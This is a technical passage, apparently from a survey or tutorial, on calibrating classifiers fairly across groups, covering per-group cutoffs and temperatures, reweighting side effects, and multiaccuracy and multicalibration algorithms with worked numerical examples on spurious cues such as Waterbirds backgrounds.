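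Rafe and Das conclude that separate cutoffs are not a dependable remedy, but this gap is a poor measure because it compares the highest and lowest of twelve noisy rates, so chance inflates it just as it inflates a worst-group ECE. Each group's hit rate, averaged over the 100 splits, falls between 86.7% and 92.3% with the shared cutoff and between 89.7% and 93.5% with separate ones. Separate cutoffs thus helped the worst group on average, but they made results vary more from split to split, and someone with only one calibration set is fully exposed to that variation.

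*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease, with about 73 calibration patients in each round of cross-validation. For patients with two copies of the risk gene variant APOE4, the hit rate fell from 86.7% with a shared cutoff to 55.6% with a separate one, against a target of 90%. If a group has n calibration cases and the cutoff is the largest of their scores, the expected hit rate is n / (n + 1). A 90% target therefore needs at least 9 cases, and a 95% target at least 19. A hit rate of 55.6% is about what one would expect from one or two cases.

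Separate cutoffs did help in larger groups. In a second cohort, the hit rate for patients with at most 12 years of education rose from 85.8% to 90.7%. For small groups, Zhong and colleagues pooled scores from several rounds of cross-validation and kept each group's cutoff from falling below the shared one. The hit rate for patients with two copies of APOE4 then rose to 91.1%, but the intervals became 1.6 times as wide.

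As Khan and Misri's results with 10 questions per group suggest, per-group temperatures should fail less abruptly than cutoffs at the 90th percentile, because a temperature depends on all the cases in a group rather than the few worst. The floor can also be applied to temperatures by never letting a small group's T fall below the shared one. This prevents a lucky sample from raising confidence, but a group that really is underconfident will stay so.

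### Changing the training instead

*Mitigating Calibration Bias Without Fixed Attribute Grouping for Improved Fairness* (Shui, Szeto and colleagues, 2023) presents Cluster-Focal, a method that needs no group labels in training or at prediction time. It first trains a network in the standard way and measures how far the network's confidence on each training case is from 1 if the prediction is correct, or from 0 if it is wrong. It then sorts the cases into four clusters by that distance and trains a second network, giving each cluster equal weight. The cluster of confident mistakes is small, so each case in it counts for much more than it did in training the first network.

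Applied to the background-only classifier, the first stage would separate the 950 images with a helpful background from the 50 with a misleading one. If the two groups then had equal total weight, the background would be right only half the time and carry no information about the label, so the second network would have to use the shape. It would be 90% accurate on every group, but 5 points less accurate overall than the background-only classifier.

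The second stage also replaces the log loss with the focal loss, −(1 − p)³ log p, where p is the probability of the true label. The focal loss gives little weight to cases that the network already classifies confidently and correctly, which counteracts the overconfidence of networks that fit their training data too closely. However, minimising it doesn't generally produce true probabilities. With two classes, a network that minimised it exactly would report about 65% where it is right 90% of the time, so it would be sensible to apply ordinary recalibration afterwards.

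Shui and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and on brain scans of 602 people with multiple sclerosis, where the task was to predict new lesion activity within two years. They split patients into two groups by age, sex or a feature of the scans, and measured ECE in the worse group. Cluster-Focal had a lower worst-group ECE than standard training and three methods for training without group labels, usually with a small loss in F1 score. When they split the multiple sclerosis patients by sex, they report that calibration error improved by about 8% and performance fell by about 2%.

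The multiple sclerosis test set has only about 180 patients. Each of two groups of 90 would have a noise floor of about 11 points at 80% confidence with ten bins, so much of the measured error may be noise. The skin-lesion results are more reliable because they use about 1,000 test photographs.

Methods that aim to improve worst-group accuracy often worsen overall calibration. The table shows figures from Yang and colleagues for CivilComments, a toxicity-detection dataset of online comments in which the spurious cue is the mention of an identity. JTT retrains with extra weight on the examples a first network misclassified, and CVaRDRO minimises the loss on the fraction of examples where it is highest.

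| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Overall ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.2% | 7.8 |
| JTT | 64.3% | 10.2 |
| CVaRDRO | 68.7% | 32.9 |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 12.3 |

Delzer and Bender also saw confidence fall when they used Group DRO on an artificial image dataset. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about half in the minority group but fell in the majority groups. Lower confidence improves calibration for a group that the network gets wrong half the time, but it can introduce calibration error in other groups.

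Part of the miscalibration comes from changing the mix of groups in training, which has a predictable effect and probably also raised the ECE of such methods on CelebA. In the CelebA training set, non-blond men outnumber blond men by 48 to 1, and the ratio among women is 3.1 to 1. Weighting the groups equally therefore multiplies the odds of "blond" by 48 for men and by 3.1 for women. For a portrait with a 20% chance of showing a blond person, a network that fits the reweighted data perfectly would predict 92% for a man and 44% for a woman. Correcting this takes a different intercept for each sex, −3.88 for men and −1.14 for women, so neither temperature scaling nor a single shared intercept is enough.

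That may help to reconcile two findings about balancing classes, a simpler intervention that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that balancing damaged the probabilities of tree-based models, but that one Platt or isotonic step on held-out data restored calibration to about its original level. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method for generating extra minority-class examples, cites simulations in which recalibration could not always repair the damage. A shared correction is enough if balancing only multiplied the odds by a constant, but not if the factor varies between groups or the model changed in other ways.

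Last-layer retraining, or DFR, has the same side effect on a smaller scale. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) describes the original procedure, which takes half of the validation set and cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. On CelebA, that leaves 91 portraits per group, so the new last layer learns from only 364 portraits, in which half of the men are blond.

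LaBonte and colleagues also tried balancing only the classes, which requires no group labels. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.6%, about the same as the 92.4% with balanced groups, because the validation images in each class are already split evenly between backgrounds. On CelebA, it gave 73.7%, compared with 87.0% with balanced groups.

DFR uses the other half of the validation set to choose its settings, so recalibrating afterwards requires a third part. A third of the CelebA validation set contains about 60 blond men, so the intercept for men would have a standard error of at least 0.13. That is small next to a correction of 3.88, so the sample is large enough to remove most of the error.

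### Why scaling class scores doesn't fix confidence

Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, improve worst-group accuracy without retraining. They multiply each class's score by its own factor, predict the class with the largest result, and choose the factors that maximize worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. On CelebA, this raised a standardly trained network's worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8%. Group DRO reached 88.4%, but it needs group labels for the training set. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) likewise scales the score of one class on Waterbirds and CelebA.

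With two classes, multiplying the "blond" probability p by a factor s only moves the decision threshold. The classifier predicts "blond" whenever p is above 1 / (1 + s), so s = 9 lowers the threshold from 50% to 10%. Many blond men have a low p because the network has learned that men are rarely blond, and the classifier labels more of them correctly at the lower threshold.

Most of the people newly labelled "blond" after scaling are not blond. A portrait with a predicted probability of blond of p = 15% now gets that label, which is wrong 85% of the time if p is correct. Dividing the scaled scores by their sum would give a confidence of 61% in a prediction that is right 15% of the time. The search for the scaling factor s is based only on which predictions are correct, so it doesn't favour probabilities that match frequencies. Scaling also can't separate cases that have the same scores. The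 background-only classifier gives every image on water 95% for "waterbird" and every image on land 5%, so its worst-group accuracy is zero for any factor.

Since the scaling amounts to setting a threshold, the decision can be kept separate from the probability. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* makes the same point about resampling, since tuning the threshold has the same effect on decisions without changing the probabilities. For CelebA, this means recalibrating p separately for men and women, reporting the result as the probability that the person is blond, and choosing the threshold according to which mistakes matter most.

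## Multiaccuracy and multicalibration step by step

Fitting a separate temperature for each group requires groups that don't overlap. But a photograph of a duck in a forest belongs to several groups at once, such as images with a land background and images whose cues conflict, and the classifier can report only one probability for it. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration require the classifier's probabilities to be right on every group in a chosen collection, called the group class, even where groups overlap. The algorithms for achieving them repeatedly find a group on which the predictions are off and correct the predictions there.

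### Definitions for a binary outcome

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced both conditions in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Both concern the probability of one particular class, whereas confidence is the probability of whichever class the classifier predicts. Here f(x) is the probability of "waterbird" that the classifier gives image x, and y is the outcome, which is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. A group c is a function of the image, with c(x) = 1 if x is in the group and 0 otherwise.

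The classifier is multiaccurate with error α if, for every group c in the group class,

|E[c(x) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α

where E is the average over all images. With α = 0, the average score in each group equals the group's share of waterbirds. Multicalibration requires the same match at each score level v, such as 0–10%, within each group:

|E[c(x) · 1[f(x) in v] · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α

The background-only classifier from the two-cue example shows the difference. It scores every image on water 95% and every image on land 5%.

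| Images | Number in 1,000 | Average score | Share of waterbirds | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water background | 500 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Land background | 500 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Cues agree | 860 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Cues conflict | 140 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Cues conflict, score 95% | 70 | 95% | 67.9% | +27.1 |
| Cues conflict, score 5% | 70 | 5% | 32.1% | −27.1 |

The classifier is exactly multiaccurate on the groups in the first four rows. It isn't multicalibrated on them, because among the conflicting images its scores are 27 points too high on water and 27 points too low on land. These errors cancel in the group's average score but not in the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, because a 5% score for "waterbird" is 95% confidence in "landbird". To control overconfidence with multiaccuracy, one can therefore let f(x) be the confidence and y be 1 when the prediction is correct.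 The conflict group then fails even multiaccuracy.

In *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) define a range of conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. They replace the indicator for a score level with a weight w(f(x)). A constant weight gives multiaccuracy, and the weight w = f gives a condition they call degree-2 multicalibration. On the conflicting images, the average of f · (y − f) is −0.12, so degree-2 multicalibration detects the error that multiaccuracy misses. They prove that this condition keeps the scores in a group from being more extreme, on average, than the true probabilities. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of classes for full multicalibration, but only polynomially for the low-degree versions.

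The meaning of α differs between papers. In the formulas above, the average runs over all images, so α limits a group's gap multiplied by its share of the population. An α of 0.01 allows a gap of 1 point for the whole population but 20 points for a group that makes up 5% of it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit the gap within the group, but exempt up to a fraction α of its members.

### The original algorithm

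The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues takes a list of groups, a tolerance α for the gap and a width λ for the score levels. It starts with a score of 50% for every case but can also start from an existing classifier's scores.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into levels of width λ.
2. For each group and each level, collect the group's members whose scores are in that level. Skip the set if it holds less than a fraction αλ of the group.
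3. Compare the set's average score with its share of positive outcomes.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to every score in the set, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
5. Go through all groups and levels again until a full pass makes no change.
6. Replace every score with the average score of its level.

Suppose the group class has two groups, images whose shape indicates a waterbird and images whose shape indicates a landbird, and the tolerance and level width are both 10 points. In a set of 2,000 images, the background-only classifier gives a score of 5% to 140 images whose shape indicates a waterbird. Of these, 45 (32.1%) are waterbirds. The gap of 27.1 points exceeds the tolerance, so the algorithm adds it to their score, which rises to 32.1%.

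The table shows this update and three more. The mean squared error is the average of (y − f)² over all images.

| Update | Images changed | Share of all images | Old score | New score | Mean squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 0.0475 |
| 1 | land background, waterbird shape | 7% | 5% | 32.1% | 0.0423 |
| 2 | water background, landbird shape | 7% | 95% | 67.9% | 0.0372 |
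| 3 | water background, waterbird shape | 43% | 95% | 99.4% | 0.0363 |
| 4 | land background, landbird shape | 43% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.0355 |

With a tolerance of 10 points, the algorithm stops after the second update because the remaining gaps are 4.4 points. With a tolerance of 4 points, it makes all four updates and reaches the best predictor from the two cues. None of the updates changes a predicted label, since no score crosses 50%. With the 97% reliable shape from the previous section, the first update would change the predicted label.

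Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a simpler version for multiaccuracy, which shifts the scores of a whole group at once. The images whose shape indicates a waterbird have an average score of 82.4%, but 90% of them are waterbirds, so it adds 7.6 points to all their scores. The scores of the 70 conflicting images per 1,000 rise from 5% to only 12.6%, and those of the 430 others rise from 95% to the maximum of 100%. After the matching update for landbird shapes, the average score is within 5 points of the truth on both shape groups and on both backgrounds, but the scores of the conflicting images are still off by about 20 points.

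### Why the algorithm stops

Each update brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. Suppose the algorithm adds δ to the scores of n images, where δ is the average difference between their true probabilities p and their scores f. The sum of squared distances to the truth falls by

Σ (p − f)² − Σ (p − f − δ)² = 2δ Σ (p − f) − nδ² = nδ²

The first update in the example has δ = 0.271 and affects 7% of the images, so the mean squared error should fall by 0.271² × 0.07 = 0.0052, as it does in the table. Cutting scores off at 0 and 1 cannot increase this error, because true probabilities lie in that range.

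The mean squared distance starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0. The algorithm makes an update only when the gap is at least α/2 and the set holds at least a fraction αλγ of all images, where γ is the share of the smallest group. Allowing for errors in the estimated gap, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that each update lowers the mean squared distance by at least α³λγ/16, so the algorithm makes at most 16/(α³λγ) updates. With a tolerance and level width of 0.1 each and a smallest group of 5%, the bound is 3.2 million updates, compared with two in the example. The bound covers the case where every update corrects the smallest possible set by the smallest possible amount.

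Since every update reduces squared error, multicalibration doesn't have to make predictions worse. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if the group class includes the score levels of an existing model, the multicalibrated predictor's mean squared error is at most 6α higher than the model's. If their predictions differ a lot, the multicalibrated predictor is more accurate.

The finished predictor is the original classifier plus an ordered list of corrections. For a new image, it goes down the list and applies each correction that matches the image's score and group. As with per-group temperatures, this requires knowing each new image's group.

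With a finite calibration set, the same images determine which sets the algorithm checks and supply the estimates for them. Each correction changes the scores, and therefore which images the next set contains. The standard argument for testing many groups on one sample doesn't apply, because it assumes a list of sets fixed in advance. Drawing new images for every update would solve this but would take a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use differential privacy, which adds noise to each answer so that it hardly depends on any one image. The algorithm submits its current average score for a set and gets back a number only when that score is clearly wrong, so the many checks that find no problem reveal little about the sample.

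### Finding a violation is a learning problem

The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. With 20 groups and 10 levels, each pass compares only 200 averages. But combining any four of CelebA's 40 attributes, each present or absent, gives about 1.5 million groups. The algorithm can't check groups that a neural network defines from pixels one by one, because there is no list of them.

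Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a faster search is possible exactly when a weak agnostic learner exists for the group class. Such a learner receives examples with labels between −1 and 1. If some group in the class correlates with the labels above a set threshold, the learner must return a function that also correlates with them, though possibly less strongly. The function need not be a group in the class. "Agnostic" means that no group has to fit the labels well.

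To search with such a learner, we label each image at a given score level with half the difference between its outcome and its score, and label all other images 0. We represent a group as a function that is +1 for members and −1 for everyone else. In the example, at the 5% level, the function for the group of waterbird shapes has a correlation of 0.019 with these labels. The learner returns some function h that correlates positively with the labels, and adding a small multiple of h to the scores at that level lowers the squared error. The earlier argument that the procedure must stop still applies.

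The reverse also holds, because a fast multicalibration algorithm can be used as a fast weak learner. If a group in the class correlates with some labels, a predictor that is multicalibrated for those labels has to give the group's members higher scores on average, so its scores also correlate with the labels. Agnostic learning is hard, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are group classes for which the running time has to grow as some power of the number of groups.

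In practice, people use an ordinary learning method, such as regression or decision trees, as the auditor. These methods aren't guaranteed to find a group with errors when one exists, so if the auditor finds nothing, either the predictor is fine or the auditor has missed a group.

### Multiaccuracy Boost

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) built a practical version of this idea in *Multiaccuracy*. Their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, needs only the classifier's outputs and a modest set of labelled examples, not group labels.

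1. Split the images into those that the original classifier scores at 50% or below and those it scores higher.
2. Train an auditor to predict the residual f(x) − y, once on all images and once on each part. Its output h(x) is positive where scores are too high and negative where they are too low.
3. For each of the three auditors, compute the average of h(x) · (f(x) − y), and pick the auditor with the highest value.
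4. If that value is at most α, stop.
5. Otherwise, multiply each score by exp(−ηh(x)), where η is a step size, and rescale so that the class probabilities add up to 1. Return to step 2 with new images.

The split in step 1 matters for the background-only classifier. An auditor that can recognise only whether the cues conflict finds no error when it searches all images, because the errors of +27 and −27 points cancel. If it searches only the images with low scores, it finds that the conflicting ones score 27 points too low. Kim and colleagues introduced the split because false positives and false negatives may have different causes, and because it helps the final model keep the original's accuracy.

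Step 5 moves the logit by an amount proportional to −h(x). This suits the two-cue example, where the right correction is 2.2 on the logit scale for every image, upwards if the shape indicates a waterbird and downwards if it indicates a landbird. On the probability scale, the same correction is 27 percentage points for some images and 4 for others. An auditor that is a simple function of the shape can therefore correct the predictions for all four combinations of cues, although multiaccuracy alone doesn't guarantee this. The correction is this simple only because the cues are independent within each label.

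In a faster variant, the auditor predicts the derivative of the log loss instead of the residual. For a waterbird with a score of 5%, the residual is −0.95 and the derivative is −20. For a landbird with the same score, they are 0.05 and 1.05. The derivative therefore gives much more weight to confident mistakes, which are typical of a minority group. Kim and colleagues smooth the values above 10 so that a few outliers don't dominate. Their auditor for face images was a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, applied to a compressed version of each image. For census data, it was a decision tree with up to five levels. The algorithm stopped after 5 and 7 rounds in the two face experiments and after 50 rounds on the census data.

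Kim and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/α². Each round uses a new batch of order 1/α² images, so the total is of order 1/α⁴. They also prove that if a group the auditor can check makes up a share γ of the images and α is at most βγ, the group's final error rate is at most three times its original rate plus 4β. For a 5% group with an original error rate of 5% and α = 0.001, the limit is 23%. They call this bound very pessimistic and don't expect error rates to rise in practice. Their theory assumes that the image determines the label.

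### Gradient boosting with the score as a feature

Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses it for multicalibration, and Meta runs the method on hundreds of its models. The user lists features, such as age or country, instead of groups, and the trees can split on these features and on the classifier's current score. In the two-cue example, a tree can split on whether the score is below 50% and then on the shape, so that one branch holds exactly the 70 images per 1,000 that the first update corrected by hand.

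1. Set aside part of the calibration set for validation.
2. Fit boosted trees to the remaining errors, using the features and the current scores, and add their output to the logits.
3. Multiply all logits by one number θ, chosen to minimise the log loss. This is temperature scaling with T = 1/θ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new scores until the loss on the validation part stops falling.
5. Fit the chosen number of rounds again on the whole calibration set.

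One round isn't always enough, because the trees correct errors at the old score levels and the correction creates new levels. If a round leaves the scores unchanged, the predictor is multicalibrated for all groups the trees can express. If the first round raises the validation loss, MCGrad returns the original classifier.

Another safeguard sets a minimum for the sum of f(1 − f) over the images in each branch of a tree. Without it, a branch could isolate a few images with very low scores that all happen to be landbirds, and lower their scores to almost zero. But this rule gives confident predictions less weight than uncertain ones. A minimum of 5 requires 20 images with scores of 50% but 106 with scores of 5%, so a small group that the classifier gets confidently wrong is harder to separate out.

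To measure multicalibration, Tax and colleagues find the score interval with the largest total error in each group and divide that error by its standard deviation under perfect calibration. The measure is the largest of these group values. For the conflicting images in a sample of 1,000, the background-only classifier's value is 7.4. A perfectly calibrated classifier would average about 1.6 on a large group.

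*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that the scores settle down over many rounds, which Tax and colleagues did not prove. After T rounds, the smallest change in the scores between successive rounds is at most proportional to 1/√T, and so is the multicalibration error on the training data. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes a finite set of possible trees, a nearly optimal fit in each round, a small enough step size and, for the log loss, logits that stay bounded. For squared error, the change can shrink by a constant factor per round, but only if small changes in the scores have little effect on what the trees can express, a condition that ordinary trees with sharp splits may not meet.

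Their bound for new data is much weaker. With p possible trees and n examples, the error is of order (p/n)^(1/6) if the number of rounds grows as (n/p)^(1/3). Halving this bound takes 64 times as many examples. With a thousand examples per possible tree, the number of rounds would be about ten, up to unknown constants. The bound also requires functions that change smoothly with the score, which ordinary trees don't. In their experiments, the method also needed early stopping on held-out data.

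### Avoiding score levels

The original algorithm needs a level width λ. Wide levels round the scores coarsely, while narrow ones contain few images. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ding and colleagues, 2025) needs no level width during fitting. It fits a single ensemble of trees of depth two to minimise the squared error. The trees can split only on the original score and group membership, so the groups must be listed, which MCGrad does not require. Depth two is enough because a violation involves one group and one range of scores.

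Jin and colleagues' guarantee depends on what they call loss saturation, which means that running the procedure a second time would hardly lower the squared error. If the second run would lower it by at most a, and rounding the final scores into levels raises it by b, the multicalibration error is at most √(a + b). For a = 0.0001 and b = 0.0003, the bound is 0.02. Because they weight each group's error by its share of the data, this bound still allows a gap of 40 percentage points in a group that makes up 5% of the data. The condition held on all their datasets, and anyone can check it by running the procedure again.

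*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) examines what the fitted functions must be able to express. If they can add a multiple of any group's indicator to the score, boosting until the loss stops falling gives multiaccuracy. If they can also make that addition only where the score falls in a given range, the same procedure gives multicalibration after one final rounding step. The paper's guarantee covers the worst group. It describes the guarantee of Haimovich and colleagues as an average over the groups, which could hide a large error in one small group.

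They prove that the final rounding is necessary in general. To see why, suppose the background-only classifier's scores rise by a millionth whenever the shape indicates a waterbird. The squared error hardly changes, but among images with exactly the same score, the share of waterbirds is now 32.1% at one score near 5% and 0.6% at another. Calibration error computed on exact scores rises from 0 to 7.6 points, and rounding to whole percentages brings it back to 0.

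Fitting without levels still requires data because, as Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out, the fitted functions must be complex enough to isolate narrow ranges of scores.

### How many examples multicalibration needs

A predictor that gives every image the overall share of waterbirds is calibrated, so calibration alone takes only on the order of 1/ε² examples, enough to estimate that share to within ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples, apart from logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε. This many examples are enough, and in the worst case no method can do with fewer. The hard case has about 1/ε different inputs, each with its own true rate, and a small collection of groups that forces the predictor to get nearly all of those rates right. Each rate takes about 1/ε² examples,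 so together they take about 1/ε³.

If the number of groups k is fixed, one can predict the average outcome for each combination of group memberships. There are at most 2ᵏ combinations, so this takes about 2ᵏ/ε² examples, which is practical only for a handful of groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* also converts earlier guarantees to its own error measure, under which the original algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁷ examples. Halving the error therefore takes 128 times as many examples, compared with 8 times at the optimal rate.

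The method that reaches the optimal rate chooses each prediction partly at random, so it could give the same image different probabilities on different occasions. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon report that Noarov and Roth have since reached the same rate without randomness.

The next table evaluates these rates for 20 groups, the smallest of which makes up 5% of the images, with a gap of at most 10 points in every group. The calculations set the unknown constants to 1, so the results are only rough guides. Where a formula needs them, the level width is 0.1 and the failure probability is 5%.

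| Goal | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | log(groups / failure probability) / (α²γ) | 12,000 |
| Multicalibration, best possible rate | 1/ε³, with ε = 0.10 × 0.05 | 8 million |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | log(groups / (αλγ · failure probability)) / (α⁴λ^1.5 γ^1.5) | 380 million |

The multiaccuracy figure is plausible. It implies about 600 images from the smallest group, and a test of ten groups needs about 230 images from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. The multicalibration figures are far too pessimistic for most problems, because the optimal rate covers the hardest possible data. It also weights each group's error by the group's share of the population, so allowing a 10-point error in a 5% group means allowing only half a point over the whole population.

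For any yes-or-no outcome, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a sample average is far from the true one. Checking 20 groups at 10 score levels means 200 comparisons, and estimating all of them to within 10 percentage points with 95% probability takes about 450 images per comparison. If the smallest group is 5% of the data and its scores are spread evenly over the ten levels, it needs 4,500 images, which means a calibration set of about 90,000. If its scores fall into only two levels, as with the background-only classifier, about 18,000 images are enough, which is close to the size of the CelebA validation set. A calibration set the size of the Waterbirds validation set would hold about 60 images from a 5% group, or six per level if spread over ten levels.

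## Whether an auditor can find the groups where the cue misleads

A multicalibration algorithm can correct only the errors its auditor finds. The auditor needs three things to find the images where a spurious cue misleads: a suitable group class, inputs that carry a more reliable cue, and held-out images in which the spurious cue fails. The group class must also be limited, because a class that is too rich includes groups on which no classifier could avoid errors.

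### Groups that go with the error

The background-only classifier is calibrated on land and on water. If the group class contains only those two groups, the auditor finds nothing wrong, and more images or a better learning method wouldn't change that.

Adding the group of images whose shape indicates a waterbird exposes the error, because its members on land have scores 27.1 points too low. These images make up 7% of the population, so the violation is 0.07 × 0.271 = 0.019. An audit with a tolerance of α = 0.02 would still pass the classifier, even though the class includes the right group. The tolerance has to be smaller than the group's share of the population times the smallest gap worth correcting.

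The group doesn't have to match the affected images exactly. A random quarter of them would still have a 27-point gap, but the violation would be a quarter as large and harder to detect.

### Inputs that carry the reliable cue

An auditor can form groups only from the inputs it receives. Here it flags images whose apparent bird shape contradicts the background. In the table, the gap shrinks as the inputs reveal the bird's shape less reliably. The last column gives a rough normal approximation of how large the whole held-out sample must be for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level.

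| Apparent shape is right | Images flagged | Accuracy on flagged images | Gap (points) | Held-out images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 67.9% | 27.1 | 65 |
| 80% | 23% | 82.6% | 12.4 | 160 |
| 70% | 32% | 89.1% | 5.9 | 420 |
| 60% | 41% | 92.7% | 2.3 | 1,900 |
| 50% | 50% | 95.0% | 0 | no number is enough |

Recorded attributes, or metadata, are the simplest inputs. Kim and colleagues tested them by predicting an invented disease from real health records. The disease followed a different formula in each of four groups defined by age and sex. Their auditor was given 4,000 people's records without age or sex, but the repair still lowered the error rate for older women from 36.8% to 26.5%. The other features must have carried enough information about age and sex to replace the missing columns. Metadata won't always be this informative. The date and location of a bird photograph,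 for example, may reveal much more about the background than about the bird.

For images, the classifier's last hidden layer is a convenient input for the auditor. It fails if the network has discarded the shape, as the background-only classifier has, but real networks often keep the shape. Retraining only the output layer raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds a lot, which would be impossible if the last hidden layer contained no information about the bird.

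An auditor that uses a separate model doesn't depend on what the classifier kept. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on a network that tells men from women in photographs of faces. The network was trained on CelebA, where it was 98.4% accurate. For the audit, they used 855 photographs from PPB, which is much more balanced by sex and skin tone. The separate model was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels. Both approaches used the same ridge regression as the auditor. The table shows error rates on 415 other people from PPB.

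| Auditor's inputs | Everyone | Women | Dark-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 9.9% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Separate autoencoder | 3.9% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Classifier's last layer | 4.3% | 7.6% | 13.6% |
| Classifier's second-to-last layer | 5.1% | 9.7% | 17.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder works best, perhaps because reconstructing a face requires keeping details such as skin color that the classifier can ignore. The evidence for a difference is weak, since the percentages imply 11 mistakes for the autoencoder and 12 for the last layer among 88 dark-skinned women in the test set.

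The results on a second collection of faces, LFW+a, don't settle the question either. The reported overall error of 4.1% with the autoencoder can't be right, because it should lie between the errors for Black people (6.0%) and everyone else (4.9%). The separate figures for women and men imply about 4.9% overall, the same as for the last layer and worse than the 4.5% for the second-to-last layer. All three inputs cut the errors on women substantially. These experiments measured classification errors, not calibration, and the classifier's problem was the scarcity of some groups in training rather than a known spurious cue.

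### Groups learned from data

*Clustered Calibration* (2025) works without a list of groups made in advance. It sorts a model's internal representations into clusters and fits a correction for each cluster, with a penalty that keeps it close to the shared correction. But the clusters follow whatever varies most in the representations. If they separate land from water, the background-only classifier is already calibrated on every cluster, so the method changes nothing.

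*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* trains a small network to rearrange a language model's hidden states so that questions with similar calibration errors lie close together. Averaging the errors of neighbouring questions then shows where the model is over- or underconfident. Across 48 combinations of 12 language models and four datasets, searching the rearranged states found a region with a higher calibration error than the whole test set in 80% of cases, compared with 58% for the raw states. The raw states mostly revealed overconfidence that was common to all questions.

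A search for the worst region will often find one by chance, so for six combinations the paper also repeated the whole procedure 20 times with the search labels shuffled. The worst region's error exceeded the overall error by 4.9 to 13.5 points with real labels, and by an average of 0 to 6.3 points with shuffled ones. The gap was larger with real labels in all six cases, but in two of them the shuffled labels produced a gap nearly half as large. These six combinations had already shown moderate or strong variation, so the check provides little evidence about the other 42.

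Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, group cases without using the classifier's errors. They train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome, then group cases that often end up in the same leaf of a tree. They call each group a pocket. A forest trained on the two-cue example could separate all four combinations of shape and background, because both cues help predict the label. The pockets with conflicting cues would then have errors of 27 points.

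One study planted an error in one region of the data in each of 15 simulated scenarios and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the flagged cases matched the affected ones. For the smaller of two error sizes, the study's method, which adds a second set of pockets from a linear model, did best in 12 scenarios. It did worse than groups fitted to the classifier's errors when the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome, such as a watermark that confuses the classifier but is unrelated to the bird. In one such case it scored 0.43 against 0.75.

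They also audited synthetic data based on patients in a care-management programme, after converting the programme's risk score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 and the average outcome was 1.36, but the predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for the one third of patient-years that had high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and 0.19 to 0.72 too high in the other four groups.

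*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) simulates subgroup errors that cancel at each score level and trains an auditor on 500 separate prompts. The auditor receives the subgroup variable directly, which makes its job easier than it would be in practice. The simulations therefore don't show whether it could infer the subgroup from a language model's outputs.

### Held-out cases where the cue fails

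If the background predicts the label correctly in every held-out image, a classifier that follows it with 100% confidence makes no errors on those images. The difference between outcome and score is zero for every image, so its average is zero for every group. An auditor using these images therefore finds no violation, however rich the class of groups it checks.

The next table shows what happens as the background's reliability approaches that point. The shape gives the correct label 90% of the time, and the classifier follows the background with confidence equal to the background's reliability.

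| Background is right | Expected misleading backgrounds in 1,000 images | Chance of none | Gap where cues conflict (points) | Held-out images needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | below 0.01% | 27.1 | 65 |
| 99% | 10 | below 0.01% | 7.3 | 310 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 0.8 | 3,100 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

The gap shrinks because the background is so reliable in these data. When the background is right in 99.9% of all images, it is right in 99.1% of those whose cues conflict, so high confidence is justified for those images too. An audit that finds almost no gap is correct about this population. But the same classifier would be only 50% accurate, at 99.9% confidence, in a place where birds and backgrounds were unrelated.

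Benchmarks can make the groups where a cue misleads look easier to find than they are. In Waterbirds, half of the validation images have a misleading background, a far larger share than in the training data.

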